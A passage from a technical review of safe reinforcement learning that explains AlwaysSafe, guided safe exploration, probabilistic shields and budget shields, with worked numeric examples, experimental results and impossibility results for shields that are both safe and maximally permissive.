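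In this example, the search would ideally have the agent take action a with probability budget / (highest plausible probability of y = 0). When the plausible range for y = 0 has narrowed to between 0.88 and 0.92, the agent takes a with probability 0.1 / 0.92 ≈ 0.109 and gets a reward of about 0.198. As it learns more, its reward approaches 0.20 from below and its expected cost approaches 0.1 from below.

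### What the theorems guarantee

Simão and colleagues first prove that the cautious policy stays within the budget. Merged states have the same costs and lead to other merged states with the same probabilities, so running the policy in the full problem produces exactly the g that the program calculated. They state the theorem for learned ranges that contain the true model, but the safety argument uses only the safety model, so bad ranges could leave the program without a solution but couldn't make the cautious policy unsafe.

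A second theorem covers the versions that sometimes use the full policy. If the ranges contain the true transition probabilities with probability at least 1 − δ, then with at least that probability every policy the agent uses has an expected cost within the budget. The proof in Simão and colleagues' supplement has two cases. Either the agent used the cautious policy, or the full policy passed the worst-case test and is therefore within the budget for every model in the ranges, including the true one.

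Both theorems require an exact safety model. If action b in the six-state example really had a cost of 0.05, the cautious policy's expected cost would be 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145, and more data wouldn't help because AlwaysSafe never updates the safety model.

Neither theorem shows that the agent will learn to do the task well. Simão and colleagues conjecture a limit on the reward lost by an agent that always uses the full policy, but their evidence that AlwaysSafe reaches the optimum comes from experiments.

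### The experiments

Simão and colleagues tested AlwaysSafe on three problems, averaging the results over 100 repetitions of the training for each. The safety model was exact throughout. In the three-state problem, only moving has a cost, and each episode had 6 steps and a budget of 3. Training lasted 100 episodes on this problem and 5,000 on the six-state example.

| Method | Three-state problem | Six-state example |
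|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | Exceeded the budget | Exceeded the budget early on, later reached the optimum |
| Full policy without a test | Within budget, reached the optimum | Exceeded the budget |
| Cautious policy | Within budget, below the optimum | Within budget, below the optimum |
| Full policy if it passes the test | Within budget, below the optimum | Within budget, but never used the full policy |
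| The same, planning with 90% of the budget | Within budget, below the optimum | Within budget, below the optimum |
| Full policy with tightening | Within budget, reached the optimum | Within budget, reached the optimum |

Planning with 90% of the budget let the agent switch to the full policy after about 500 runs of the six-state example. But with that 10% margin, even an agent that has learned everything can earn only 0.09 + 0.1 = 0.19. Tightening works better because its margin shrinks as the agent learns.

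The third problem was the 4 by 6 cliff grid, where cells next to the cliff have a cost of 2 and cells one row further away have a cost of 1. With a budget of 2, the best policy picks one of two paths by a coin toss. OptCMDP exceeded the budget for hundreds of runs, while AlwaysSafe never did. AlwaysSafe also lost less reward during training, because a fall subtracts 100 from the reward, so staying away from the cliff helps with both objectives.

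The cliff problem is a weak test of splitting because it used no reduction, so AlwaysSafe began with the complete transition probabilities, which OptCMDP had to learn. The result shows the value of knowing the dynamics in advance, and it would have been the same without identifying any safety variables.

The experiments also didn't use the ranges that the second theorem requires. According to the supplement, the margin of error for a probability p after n observations was 1/n + √(p(1 − p)/n), which is narrower than the theory allows and doesn't depend on δ. With a true probability of 0.9 and 100 observations, the top of this range is below 0.9 about 7% of the time. The consequences are minor here, since even with an estimate of 0.85, for example, the tightened policy has an expected cost of about 0.1005. But an average over 100 repetitions could easily hide excesses of this size. Simão's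 thesis adds that the agents knew which states could follow each state, which kept the linear programs small.

#### Further tests in the thesis

Early in training, tightening can produce a full policy so restrictive that the cautious policy would earn more. Simão therefore adds a lower limit on β, below which the agent uses the cautious policy. Over 300 runs of the three-state problem, the agent earned about 67 less total reward than the optimum without a limit on β, about 43 less with a limit near 0.9, and about 211 less with the cautious policy alone. In the six-state example, low limits did best. Over 10,000 runs, the cautious policy earned about 201 less than the optimum, while tightening without a limit earned about 12.5 less. The cautious policy's shortfall matches the difference of 0.02 in reward per run between 0.18 and 0.20.

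A longer version of the six-state example, with 20 positions and a budget of 0.5, tested whether the safety limit interferes with exploration. The agent can collect a small reward by resetting or a larger one by continuing to the end. AlwaysSafe with tightening found the best policy within the budget, but Q-learning didn't, even though it had no cost limit.

AlwaysSafe did worse on a small taxi problem with a budget of 0 for running out of fuel. That budget can't be tightened, because any fraction of 0 is 0. The worst-case test doesn't help either, because it includes every transition within the learned ranges, even those that contradict the safety model. A full policy therefore fails the test as long as those ranges leave any chance of an empty tank. Simão tried only the cautious policy and the full policy without a test. The cautious policy never ran out of fuel, but it had no access to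 the passenger's location or destination and didn't become optimal. The full policy eventually solved the task, but it ran out of fuel in early runs.

### Guided safe exploration

A linear program over a table of states can't handle a robot with continuous positions and sensor readings. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023), which shares three authors with AlwaysSafe, therefore uses neural networks and transfers a safe policy instead of a safety model. An agent called the guide first trains in a laboratory or simulator, where unsafe behavior is acceptable. It observes costs but no task rewards. The guide then protects a second agent, the student, while the student learns the real task.

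The guide might know only its own position and the position of a threat, while each real task also has a goal position. A mapping drops the goal so that the guide can act in the real task. Yang and colleagues prove that a policy that is safe in the laboratory is also safe in the real task under three assumptions:

1. Both tasks have the same actions.
2. The laboratory budget is no larger than the real one.
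3. States that the mapping merges have the same expected future cost for each action, under every policy for the real task.

The third assumption is stricter than necessary because it covers every policy, including those that use the dropped variables. Suppose y stays fixed during each run of the six-state example. A policy that always takes the rewarded action then has an expected cost of 1 if it starts with y = 0 and 0 if it starts with y = 1, so dropping y violates the assumption. But the guide doesn't observe y, so its expected cost is the same in both cases. Cost-model irrelevance, the condition AlwaysSafe relies on, would be enough for the guide.

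A guide that stood still would be safe but wouldn't teach the student much, so Yang and colleagues reward the guide for moving far at each step and for varying its actions. The student gets a bonus for choosing actions that the guide would be likely to choose. This bonus grows when the student is unsafe and shrinks as the student becomes safe. In the more successful of two schemes for sharing control, the student starts each run, and the guide takes over for the rest of the run as soon as there is any safety cost.

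Yang and colleagues tested this method on three simulated navigation tasks, the hardest of which had eight hazards in new positions each time. Over 10 repetitions, only this method and one competitor stayed safe throughout training, and the competitor had access to an expert already trained on the real task. Agents that learned from scratch exceeded the budget at first, and on the hardest task they never became safe. Starting from a pretrained policy didn't prevent violations either. These comparisons leave out the harm and training time in the laboratory. Yang and colleagues justify both by reusing the guide for many tasks.

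The theorem applies to the guide but not the student, and the guide takes over only after something has gone wrong. Intervening that late can work when the budget allows several minor incidents per run, as in these tasks. It would not help in the six-state example, because the only possible cost comes from the last decision. A student that always took the rewarded action would have an expected cost of 0.9 with or without a guide.

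#### Switching before the harm

SOOPER, the method of Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, switches earlier. It also has a safe policy to fall back on, and lets the learning agent take action a at step t only if

cost so far + γᵗ × Q(s, a) < budget

where Q(s, a) is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking a and then following the safe policy. Otherwise the safe policy takes over. The agent trains in a learned model where each run ends at the moment of the switch and pays only what the safe policy would earn from there. It therefore learns to avoid triggering the switch when it can do better by itself.

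Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this keeps the expected cost within the budget in every training run. The proof requires smooth dynamics and costs, well-calibrated uncertainty estimates, and a fallback policy that is safe under every model initially considered plausible. In simulation, SOOPER satisfied the constraints on all five tasks with mismatched dynamics. The team also trained it on a real remote-controlled car that had to drive around tires to reach a goal. Over five repetitions, it earned roughly twice the fallback policy's reward and stayed within the limit throughout.

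Checking each action against the whole budget can be stricter than limiting the average. The six-state example doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions, but we can still apply the rule to it. If the fallback policy always takes b, the rule blocks a every time, because taking a once has a cost of 1, which exceeds the budget of 0.1. The agent then earns 0.10, less than the cautious policy's 0.18.

### Starting from a safe policy without a safety model

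Much of the recent theory also starts with a safe policy, but doesn't assume that anyone knows the dynamics or the costs. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, study agents that must keep the expected cost within the budget in every run, even if the rewards change arbitrarily from run to run. The agent randomly chooses between the safe policy and a new one at the start of each run. If w is the highest plausible expected cost of the new policy and b is an upper limit on the expected cost of the safe one, it picks the safe policy with probability

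(w − budget) / (w − b)

whenever w is above the budget. Suppose w = 0.125, as for the full policy in the six-state example. If the safe policy never has a cost, the agent uses it in 0.025 / 0.125 = 20% of runs. The average cost is then at most 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.1. But if the safe policy has an expected cost of 0.09, the agent has to use it in 0.025 / 0.035 ≈ 71% of runs, which leaves far fewer for learning.

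The difference between the budget and the known limit on the safe policy's cost is the starting margin, d. Zuo and Stradi's algorithm avoids paying for a small d throughout training by first searching for a policy with a larger margin, staying within the budget as it does so. If ρ is the largest margin that any policy achieves, the total reward lost over T runs grows as

√T / ρ + 1 / (dρ)

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. They prove that no algorithm that stays safe can do better in general. With ρ = 0.1, d = 0.01 and a million runs, the two terms are 10,000 and 1,000. Their improved analysis of an earlier algorithm gives √T / d, or 100,000.

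A designer can use a safety model to calculate a starting policy before the agent has collected any data. In the six-state example, a cautious policy calculated with a budget of 0.05 would leave a margin of 0.05.

Other results differ in how much violation they allow and when. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) achieves zero violation for problems with linear structure, and the agent has to use its known safe policy in only a logarithmic number of runs. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) uses a safety margin that shrinks roughly as t^(−1/6), so after a million runs it is about a tenth its initial size. Some violations still occur, but their total barely grows as training continues. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) also limits total violation without eliminating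 it. It sets a limit at each step, so staying well under the limit at one step can't make up for exceeding it at another. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) trains an agent on a family of related tasks and guarantees safety on new ones. Its experiments use grid navigation.

#### Testing a new policy on old data

Developers often train a new policy in a simulator and then have to decide whether it is safe to use. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) tests the new policy on data from the safe policy already in use, so the new policy doesn't have to act before that decision is made. The method reweights each recorded cost by how much more or less likely the new policy is than the current one to take the same actions.

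In the six-state example, suppose the old policy is the cautious policy and the new one is the unsafe full policy. When y = 0, the old policy takes a with probability 0.1 and the new one with probability 0.125, so each cost recorded under the old policy counts as 0.125 / 0.1 = 1.25. The old policy takes a with y = 0 in 9% of runs, so the average is 0.09 × 1.25 = 0.1125, the correct expected cost. Costs recorded when y = 1 have a weight of 0 because the new policy never takes a there. The calculation doesn't require knowing how often y = 0 occurs.

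Tangri and Calliess approve the new policy only if an upper confidence limit on this average is within the budget. As with the worst-case test in AlwaysSafe, a policy that uses the whole budget will almost never pass. The method also can't assess actions that the old policy never takes, so data from a policy that always chose b can't be used to evaluate a.

An inaccurate simulator doesn't weaken the guarantee, but it can increase the amount of real data needed for approval. To cover an unlimited number of updates, Tangri and Calliess divide the permitted probability of error among the tests. With a total of 5%, the simplest scheme gives 2.5% to the first test, about 0.8% to the second and about 0.4% to the third, and the shares never add up to more than 5%. Their own scheme wastes less of the permitted error by passing a successful test's share on to later tests. The guarantee requires a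 safe initial policy, a known upper limit on the weights, and test data that developers haven't used to train or select the new policies.

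## Blocking unsafe actions with a model of the safety variables alone

AlwaysSafe plans a complete policy before each run, and its linear program must include every variable the policy uses. A shield leaves the planning to the agent and uses the safety model to block individual actions that are too risky, so the agent can learn the task with any algorithm and any number of task-only variables. Some shields give the agent a list of permitted actions, while others replace an unsafe action after the agent chooses it. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) surveys both kinds.

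The first shields for learning agents blocked every action that could ever lead to harm. That works if the agent can avoid harm with certainty, but a robot that shares a warehouse with unpredictable vehicles usually can't. Later shields therefore permit some risk, which makes strong guarantees much harder to get.

### Building a shield

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, consider an agent that moves around a map with other moving agents, which they call adversaries. The agent collects tokens, such as the dots in Pac-Man or the packages in a warehouse, and harm means colliding with an adversary. They build the shield in four steps:

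1. Watch each adversary on small maps and estimate how likely it is to move in each direction, given its own position and the agent's rough location relative to it (near or far, north or south).
2. Drop the tokens. The remaining model records only where everyone is and whose turn it is. Jansen and colleagues call it the safety-relevant quotient, since "quotient" is the mathematical term for the result of merging states.
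3. For each state and action, calculate the lowest achievable risk, which is the probability of harm if the agent takes that action and then acts as safely as possible.
4. Allow an action only if δ × (its lowest achievable risk) ≤ (the lowest achievable risk of the best action), where δ is a number from 0 to 1.

Suppose three actions have lowest achievable risks of 0.01, 0.015 and 0.04. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows actions with up to twice the lowest of these risks, or 0.02, so it blocks only the third action. With δ = 1 it allows only the safest action, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing. The shield always allows the safest action, so the agent always has at least one action available.

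On a classic Pac-Man map, the safety model has about 10¹² states and the full model about 10⁵⁰. Each dot doubles the number of states because it is either present or eaten, so about 126 dots would account for the difference.

Dropping the tokens is correct only if the adversaries ignore them. That is plausible for ghosts, which chase Pac-Man, but less clear in the warehouse, where the other fork-lifts also fetch packages. If those fork-lifts head for shelves that still have packages, the packages are parents of the fork-lifts' positions, and the closure procedure would keep the packages in the safety model.

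### Pac-Man and the warehouse

Pac-Man earns 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the map. It loses 1 point per step and 500 if a ghost catches it. Jansen and colleagues trained agents for 300 games on each of four maps, with and without a shield.

| Ghosts | Map | Average score without shield | Average score with shield | Win rate without shield | Win rate with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
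| 1 | 9 × 7 | −360 | 535 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 17 × 6 | −196 | 254 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 17 × 10 | −221 | −41 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 27 × 25 | −129 | 340 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The learner was very simple, with only three features, such as the distance to the nearest dot, which may partly explain the low win rates without a shield. Acting safely also helps the learner earn reward in this game, because a ghost that catches Pac-Man ends the run and subtracts 500. A shield would look less helpful in a problem like the six-state example, where the harmful action is often the rewarded one.

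With four ghosts, the shield postponed the harm but didn't prevent it. It raised the score by almost 470 points without producing any wins. Since nearly every game ended with the 500-point penalty, Pac-Man must have eaten at least 84 dots per game with the shield and at least 37 without it.

In the warehouse, a forklift had to deliver packages through a crowded area near the exit. Jansen and colleagues shielded only the crossings closest to the exit. The success rate was 0.16 with no shielded crossings, 0.31 with two and 0.71 with eight. Shielding more than eight made little further difference, so a designer who knows where the danger is can avoid much of the computation.

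### Looking only ten steps ahead

Even 10¹² states are too many to analyze at once. Jansen and colleagues calculate the risk separately for each starting state and look only ten steps ahead, so each calculation involves about a million states and can leave out adversaries too far away to reach the agent. The largest Pac-Man map still took about six hours. They also keep the horizon short because the probability of harm over an unlimited run is often 1 whatever the agent does, and because errors in the learned model accumulate over time.

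However, the agent can be doomed before the shield detects any risk. Suppose Pac-Man can turn into a dead-end corridor 12 cells long with a ghost right behind it. If both move at the same speed, the ghost can't catch Pac-Man within ten steps, so the shield gives the corridor a risk of 0. A few steps later, every action has a risk of 1. The shield then allows them all, because its rule compares each action with the least risky one.

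Small risks also add up over a run: 1% in each ten-step stretch comes to about 18% over 200 steps.

Short horizons remain common. Könighofer and colleagues describe short-horizon shields for 31 Atari games. They also describe a version that calculates the next few steps between the agent's decisions instead of storing a table in advance. This version has no upper limit on its computing time, so it suits agents that can stop and wait.

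Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also use a finite horizon, but they compare each action's risk with a fixed threshold instead of the best available risk. In their example, a vehicle is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7. If the vehicle keeps its speed, it will be at position 5 after one step and will then collide within two more steps even if it brakes. The shield therefore requires it to brake now. If every action's risk is above the threshold, the shield allows only the safest action. Rieder and colleagues also generate small decision trees that explain the shield's decisions with conditions such as "the obstacle is less than 5 meters away". These trees are much easier to check than a table with thousands of entries.

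### Treating adversaries one at a time

The second shortcut is to calculate a separate risk for each ghost and combine the results as if the captures were independent events. If the risks are r₁ and r₂, the combined risk is r₁ + r₂ − r₁r₂.

For a fixed policy, the independence assumption can't cause a large error when the risks are small. Two risks of 0.1 give a combined risk of 0.19 if they are independent, and the true figure is always between 0.1 and 0.2.

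But the shield uses the *lowest achievable* risk for each ghost, and the best way to avoid one ghost may lead straight to another. Suppose Pac-Man is in a corridor with a ghost approaching from each end. It can escape the left ghost by running right and the right ghost by running left, so each separate risk is 0 and the combined risk is also 0, but the true risk is 1. Adding the best task score and the best safety score of a machine that has only one speed setting is the same mistake. It can also affect safety subsystems that share controls.

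Jansen and colleagues attribute the poor results with three and four ghosts to the short horizon, which kept the shield from acting early enough to prevent Pac-Man from being surrounded. Treating the ghosts separately may have contributed, because a single ghost can't surround Pac-Man. If so, a longer horizon alone wouldn't have solved the problem.

### Why a limit on each action doesn't limit the whole run

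Even with an unlimited horizon and an exact model, a rule that compares each action's risk with the lowest available risk doesn't limit the total risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a three-step problem. In each of the first two steps, the agent can choose a safe action or one that causes harm with probability 0.1. The last step has an unavoidable 0.1 probability of harm.

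| Optional risks taken | Total probability of harm |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| One | 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 |
| Both | 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 |

Suppose the limit is 0.2, so the agent may take one optional risk but not both. At the first choice, the lowest achievable risk is 0.19 after the risky action and 0.1 after the safe one. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows the risky action because 0.19 is less than twice 0.1. If the agent survives, the two risks are the same at the second choice, so the shield allows the risky action again and the total risk exceeds the limit. With ten optional risks in a row, the total risk would be 1 − 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.69.

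No value of δ solves this, because the shield treats both choices alike and will allow either both risks or neither. Whether the shield should allow the second risk depends on what the agent did at the first choice, which the shield doesn't record.

The "lowest achievable risk" is the risk if the agent acts as safely as possible from now on, but the real agent is looking for reward. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can make harm likely. They mention a stricter alternative, which calculates each risk as if the agent will make the worst possible choices later and blocks any action whose risk is above a fixed threshold. But this can leave the agent with no permitted actions.

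The ratio rule can also be too strict. In the six-state example, action b has a risk of 0 at x = 1. Any δ above 0 then blocks a completely, because a's risk is greater than any multiple of 0. The agent earns 0.10 and leaves the whole budget of 0.1 unused.

### No shield is both safe and maximally permissive

An ideal shield is both safe and maximally permissive. A shield is safe if it keeps every agent within the limit, and maximally permissive if it never interferes with a policy that is already within the limit. A shield can have both properties when the limit is 0, but Heck and colleagues prove that when the limit is strictly between 0 and 1, some problems have no shield with both.

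Their proof uses a very small problem. An agent enters room 1 or room 2, each with probability 0.5. In either room, it can take a safe action or a harmful one that always causes harm. The limit on the probability of harm is 0.5. Consider three agents:

| Agent | In room 1 | In room 2 | Total probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Harmful | Safe | 0.5 |
| B | Safe | Harmful | 0.5 |
| C | Harmful | Harmful | 1 |

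A maximally permissive shield can't interfere with A or B, so it has to allow A's harmful action in room 1 and B's harmful action in room 2. But C behaves exactly like A in room 1 and like B in room 2, so the shield never stops C, and C causes harm every time.

Adding a first step that often ends the run extends the result to other limits. For a limit of 0.1, for example, the first step could end the run in harm with probability 0.05, end it safely with probability 0.85, and lead to the two rooms with probability 0.1. The total risk of harm is then at most 0.1 exactly when the risk in the two-room problem is at most 0.5.

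The shield lacks information about what the agent would have done in the other room. A better safety model wouldn't help, since the model in this example is already exact. AlwaysSafe avoids this problem because it tests the complete policy before the run starts.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Heck and colleagues therefore propose shields that give up part of the ideal. An optimistic shield is maximally permissive but not always safe. At each step, it adds up

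(probability of the run so far) × (lowest achievable risk after the agent's choice − lowest achievable risk before it)

and blocks any choice that would push this total above the limit minus the lowest achievable risk at the start. In the three-step problem, that leaves an allowance of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The first optional risk uses 0.19 − 0.1 = 0.09. The second would use another 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081, so the shield blocks it, and the total risk is 0.19. In the two-room problem, however, the allowance is 0.5 and the harmful action uses 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in either room. The shield allows both, because its calculation for each room supposes that the agent acts safely in the other.

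A pessimistic shield assumes the worst case for everything it can't observe. In the three-step problem, the worst possible total is 0.271, so the agent must reduce it by 0.071 before taking a risk. Skipping the first risk reduces the worst total to 0.19, which is enough, and the shield then allows the second. The shield always keeps the agent within the limit, but in the two-room problem it blocks the harmful action in both rooms and so leaves all of the permitted risk unused.

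Between these two are saturated shields, which are safe but would become unsafe if they allowed any additional policy. In the two-room problem, a saturated shield might allow the harmful action with probability up to p in room 1 and up to 1 − p in room 2, for a total risk of at most 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5. Every p from 0 to 1 gives a different saturated shield. The shield with p = 1 restricts agent B but not agent A. Someone has to decide which risks the agent may take, and the safety model isn't enough to make that decision because it doesn't include the reward.

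Heck and colleagues start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then use a log of the agent's past choices to decide what else to allow. They go through the log and permit each choice, given the history that led to it, if the enlarged shield would still be safe. The order matters because an early permission can use up allowed risk that a more useful choice would need later.

An agent can also build the log as it works, with the shield updated between runs. Updating it during a run would be unsafe, even if every version of the shield were safe on its own. In the two-room problem, whichever room the agent enters, it would get permission for the harmful action there because no permission exists yet for the other room, and it would then cause harm.

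Heck and colleagues compared these shields on small planning problems. Each cell of the table gives the probability of harm, followed by the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed. In all three rows, the agent pursues reward and ignores safety. The fixed-margin shield blocks actions whose risk exceeds the lowest available risk by more than a set amount.

| Problem and limit | No shield | Safest actions only | Fixed margin | Built from a log |
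|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor, 0.1 | 0.125 | 0; 2% | 0; 2% | 0.100; 20% |
| Battery management, 0.05 | 0.479 | 0; 77% | 0.479; 100% | 0.050; 85% |
| Large drone delivery, 0.2 | 0.912 | 0; 16% | 0.139; 92% | 0.200; 74% |

The fixed-margin shield had no effect on battery management, where the risk stayed at almost ten times the limit. On the drone problem, it did better on both measures than the shield built from a log. A designer could not have predicted from the fixed margin alone which result to expect.

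The constructed shields need a lot of experience because each permission applies to only one history. In most cases, permissiveness came close to its maximum after about 40,000 construction steps. Shields that ignored the history were more compact but often much less permissive. All of this work uses the full model, and Heck and colleagues leave extending it to a safety model for future work.

### Giving the agent a risk budget to spend

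A designer can also guarantee a limit on the total probability of harm by dividing it among the steps in advance. *RECREG* (2026) allows the agent's action at step t only if a known safe policy could then take over with a risk below εₜ. If the εₜ add up to at most ε, the total probability of harm is at most ε. But the shares stay fixed even if the agent has taken no risks so far. If a limit of 0.1 is split equally over ten steps, each step gets 0.01, so the shield always blocks an action with a risk of 0.05.

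Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent decide how to spend its risk. They add the remaining budget b to the state, starting at the overall limit. At each step, the agent chooses its action probabilities π(a) and also declares a new budget b(s′) for every state s′ that might come next. The shield enforces two conditions:

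Σ π(a) P(s′ | s, a) b(s′) ≤ b, where the sum runs over all actions a and next states s′

b(s′) ≥ the lowest achievable risk from s′

The first condition means that the budget can't increase on average. The second ensures that the agent can always stay within its remaining budget. Together, they keep the probability of harm from exceeding the starting budget. A harmful state has a lowest achievable risk of 1, so the budget has to be 1 whenever harm occurs. The average budget is therefore at least the probability of harm, and it never rises above its starting value.

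In the three-step problem with a limit of 0.2, an agent that takes the first optional risk must satisfy 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × b ≤ 0.2, so its budget b at the second choice is at most 0.111. Taking the second risk for certain would require a budget of 0.19, so the agent can take it with a probability of only about 0.12, which brings the total to 0.2. If the agent skips the first risk, its budget stays at 0.2 and it can take the second for certain.

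Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield is safe and also preserves the best safe policy. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because their agent has to commit in advance. In the two-room problem, it must divide its budget between the rooms before it knows which one it will enter, for example 1 for room 1 and 0 for room 2. This division gives the shield information that an ordinary shield lacks.

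The method needs an estimate of the lowest achievable risk that is never below the true value. The usual algorithm starts from 0 and works upward, so stopping it early gives an estimate that is too low. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a version that also calculates an upper bound. A tighter upper bound lets the agent get closer to the best safe reward, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below the limit.

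The shield kept the agent safe throughout training in all six small environments tested, with limits between 0.001 and 0.05. In Pac-Man with one ghost, the safety model left out the coins but still had more than 100,000 states. In a data-streaming task, harm meant using a fast connection more than 20 times in 40 steps, so the safety model had to count the uses. This gave it 22 times as many states as the 21 buffer levels alone. The shielded agent usually learned a little more slowly than an unshielded one, and the difference was larger when the direct route crossed lava and the safe route was a detour.

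An overall limit can still permit a high risk in rare situations. In *SC2*, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli extend the method to several limits at once and to nested limits. For example, a designer could require that, with probability 0.95, the robot stays in situations where its chance of avoiding a collision is at least 0.99. The state then needs a separate number for each limit.

### The reward that a safety model can cost

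A budget shield built on a correct safety abstraction is sound, meaning it keeps the agent safe. The proof that it is also optimal, meaning it still allows the best safe policy, requires the extra condition mentioned earlier, that each history of merged states and actions determines the full history.

Pac-Man's coins meet this condition. If every cell starts with a coin, Pac-Man's past positions determine which coins are left. A shield therefore loses nothing by ignoring the coins. The six-state example doesn't meet the condition.

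To see how much reward this loses, suppose that taking action a at x = 1 is the violation and the limit is 0.1. The safety model contains only x, and every run moves from x = 0 to x = 1, so the model's budget at x = 1 can't depend on y and averages at most 0.1. The agent observes y, so it can take b whenever y = 1, but when y = 0 the shield lets it take a with probability at most 0.1. Its reward is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19.

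A shield built on the full model would let the agent declare a budget of 0 for y = 1 and 1/9 for y = 0, since 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1. That gives the optimal reward of 0.20.

| Method | Probability of a when y = 0 | Probability of a when y = 1 | Reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio shield | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Cautious policy from AlwaysSafe | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Budget shield, safety model | 0.1 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
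| Budget shield, full model | 1/9 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The budget shield beats the cautious policy because it only limits how often the agent takes a, and the agent can use y to decide when. More experience can't close the remaining gap, because that would require using the fact that y = 0 in nine runs out of ten, which the safety model leaves out. AlwaysSafe with tightening approaches 0.20 because it tests policies using what it has learned about y.

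Here the shield has the same effect as limiting the expected cost separately for each value of y, so it keeps any one customer from bearing all the risk. However, it lowers the reward from 1 to 0.91 in the version where y = 0 is rare.

### Shields for dynamics learned from samples

The 2025 shield guarantees safety only if it uses the exact transition probabilities for the safety variables. In their 2026 paper, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate these probabilities from samples and give each one a range. They change only the shield's first condition, which now requires the average next budget to stay within the current budget under the worst probabilities in the ranges. If the ranges contain the true probabilities, every policy the shield allows is safe.

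Small samples make the ranges wide. If a robot's brakes never fail in 10 attempts, a 95% range for the probability of failure still goes up to 31%. After 100 attempts without a failure, it goes up to 3.6%. A shield can't guarantee a 5% limit if the worst case for the safest action is 31%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues couldn't construct a shield from the smallest samples on a slippery version of Pac-Man.

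All the ranges have to be correct at once, so the permitted error is divided among them. This is another reason to separate the safety variables. The safety model for coffee spills in the office has 10 states and four actions, which give 40 state-action pairs and at most 400 transitions. The full model has 1,600 pairs and up to 640,000 transitions. With an overall confidence of 95%, after 100 attempts without a failure, the upper limit on the failure probability is about 0.09 in the safety model and 0.16 in the full model. Collecting 100 samples per pair takes 4,000 samples for the safety model and 160,000 for the full model.

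Samples also can't rule out an outcome that has never occurred. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the designer knows which transitions are possible, or that every possible transition has at least some known minimum probability. The second assumption is risky because a rare accident that nobody has yet observed may be less likely than the chosen minimum. The shield must also observe the safety variables correctly, which is a separate problem when some of them are hidden.

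The experiments covered two variants each of data streaming, a grid with bombs, and Pac-Man, with 10 to 20,000 samples per state-action pair. The new shields met their safety limits wherever they could be constructed. With more samples, their reward approached that of a shield that used the true probabilities. A shield that used estimated probabilities as if they were exact often earned a high reward, but it frequently missed the safety limit with a small or moderate number of samples.

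Each safety measurement used only 15 runs, and the results are averaged over three repetitions of training. That is too few runs to check a low limit. If the limit were 1% and a shield's true violation rate were 5%, there would still be a 46% chance of seeing no violations in 15 runs and a 10% chance of seeing none in 45. A shield that exactly met the 1% limit would have at least one violation in 15 runs about 14% of the time, and a single violation gives a measured rate of 6.7%. The evidence that the new shields are safe therefore comes mainly from the theorem, and the experiments are more informative about how much reward the agent gives up when samples are scarce.

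## What the agent must be able to observe

A shield looks up the current safety state to find the permitted actions, so it needs to know what that state is. Most of the methods described so far take this for granted. Between them, they require three things:

1. The agent sees the current value of every safety variable.
2. If it learns or tracks costs from experience, it sees each cost when the cost occurs.
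3. The safety state contains everything from the past that affects future costs.

The cautious policy in AlwaysSafe doesn't need to observe costs, because it calculates them from the safety model. Guided safe exploration must observe them, because the guide takes over when a cost occurs.

### Planning with a belief

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent receives an observation z instead of the state. The observation has probability O(z | s′) when the true state is s′. The agent keeps a belief b over the states and updates it after taking action a and observing z:

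b′(s′) = O(z | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(z | b, a), where the sum runs over all states s

The sum gives the probability of each next state before the observation, the factor O(z | s′) gives more weight to states in which the observation is likely, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. The office robot updated its beliefs this way when it reasoned about its unreliable mail sensor.

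If the state splits into task-only variables and safety variables, keeping a separate belief about each part usually doesn't work, even when the safety variables change independently of everything else.

### A late parcel and a wet floor

Suppose the warehouse robot can't sense whether the floor is wet. The floor is wet with probability 0.2. A parcel is late with probability 0.6 if the floor is wet and 0.2 if it is dry. The robot may drive fast only if the probability of a wet floor is at most 0.3.

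| Parcel | Wet floor | Dry floor | Total | Probability of wet, given this result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| On time | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.11 |

The closure procedure makes the floor a safety variable and the parcel's lateness a task-only variable, since a late parcel doesn't make the floor wet. A monitor built on this split doesn't use parcel data, so it keeps its estimate of the probability that the floor is wet at 0.2 and lets the robot drive fast. But after a late parcel that probability is 0.43, well over the limit.

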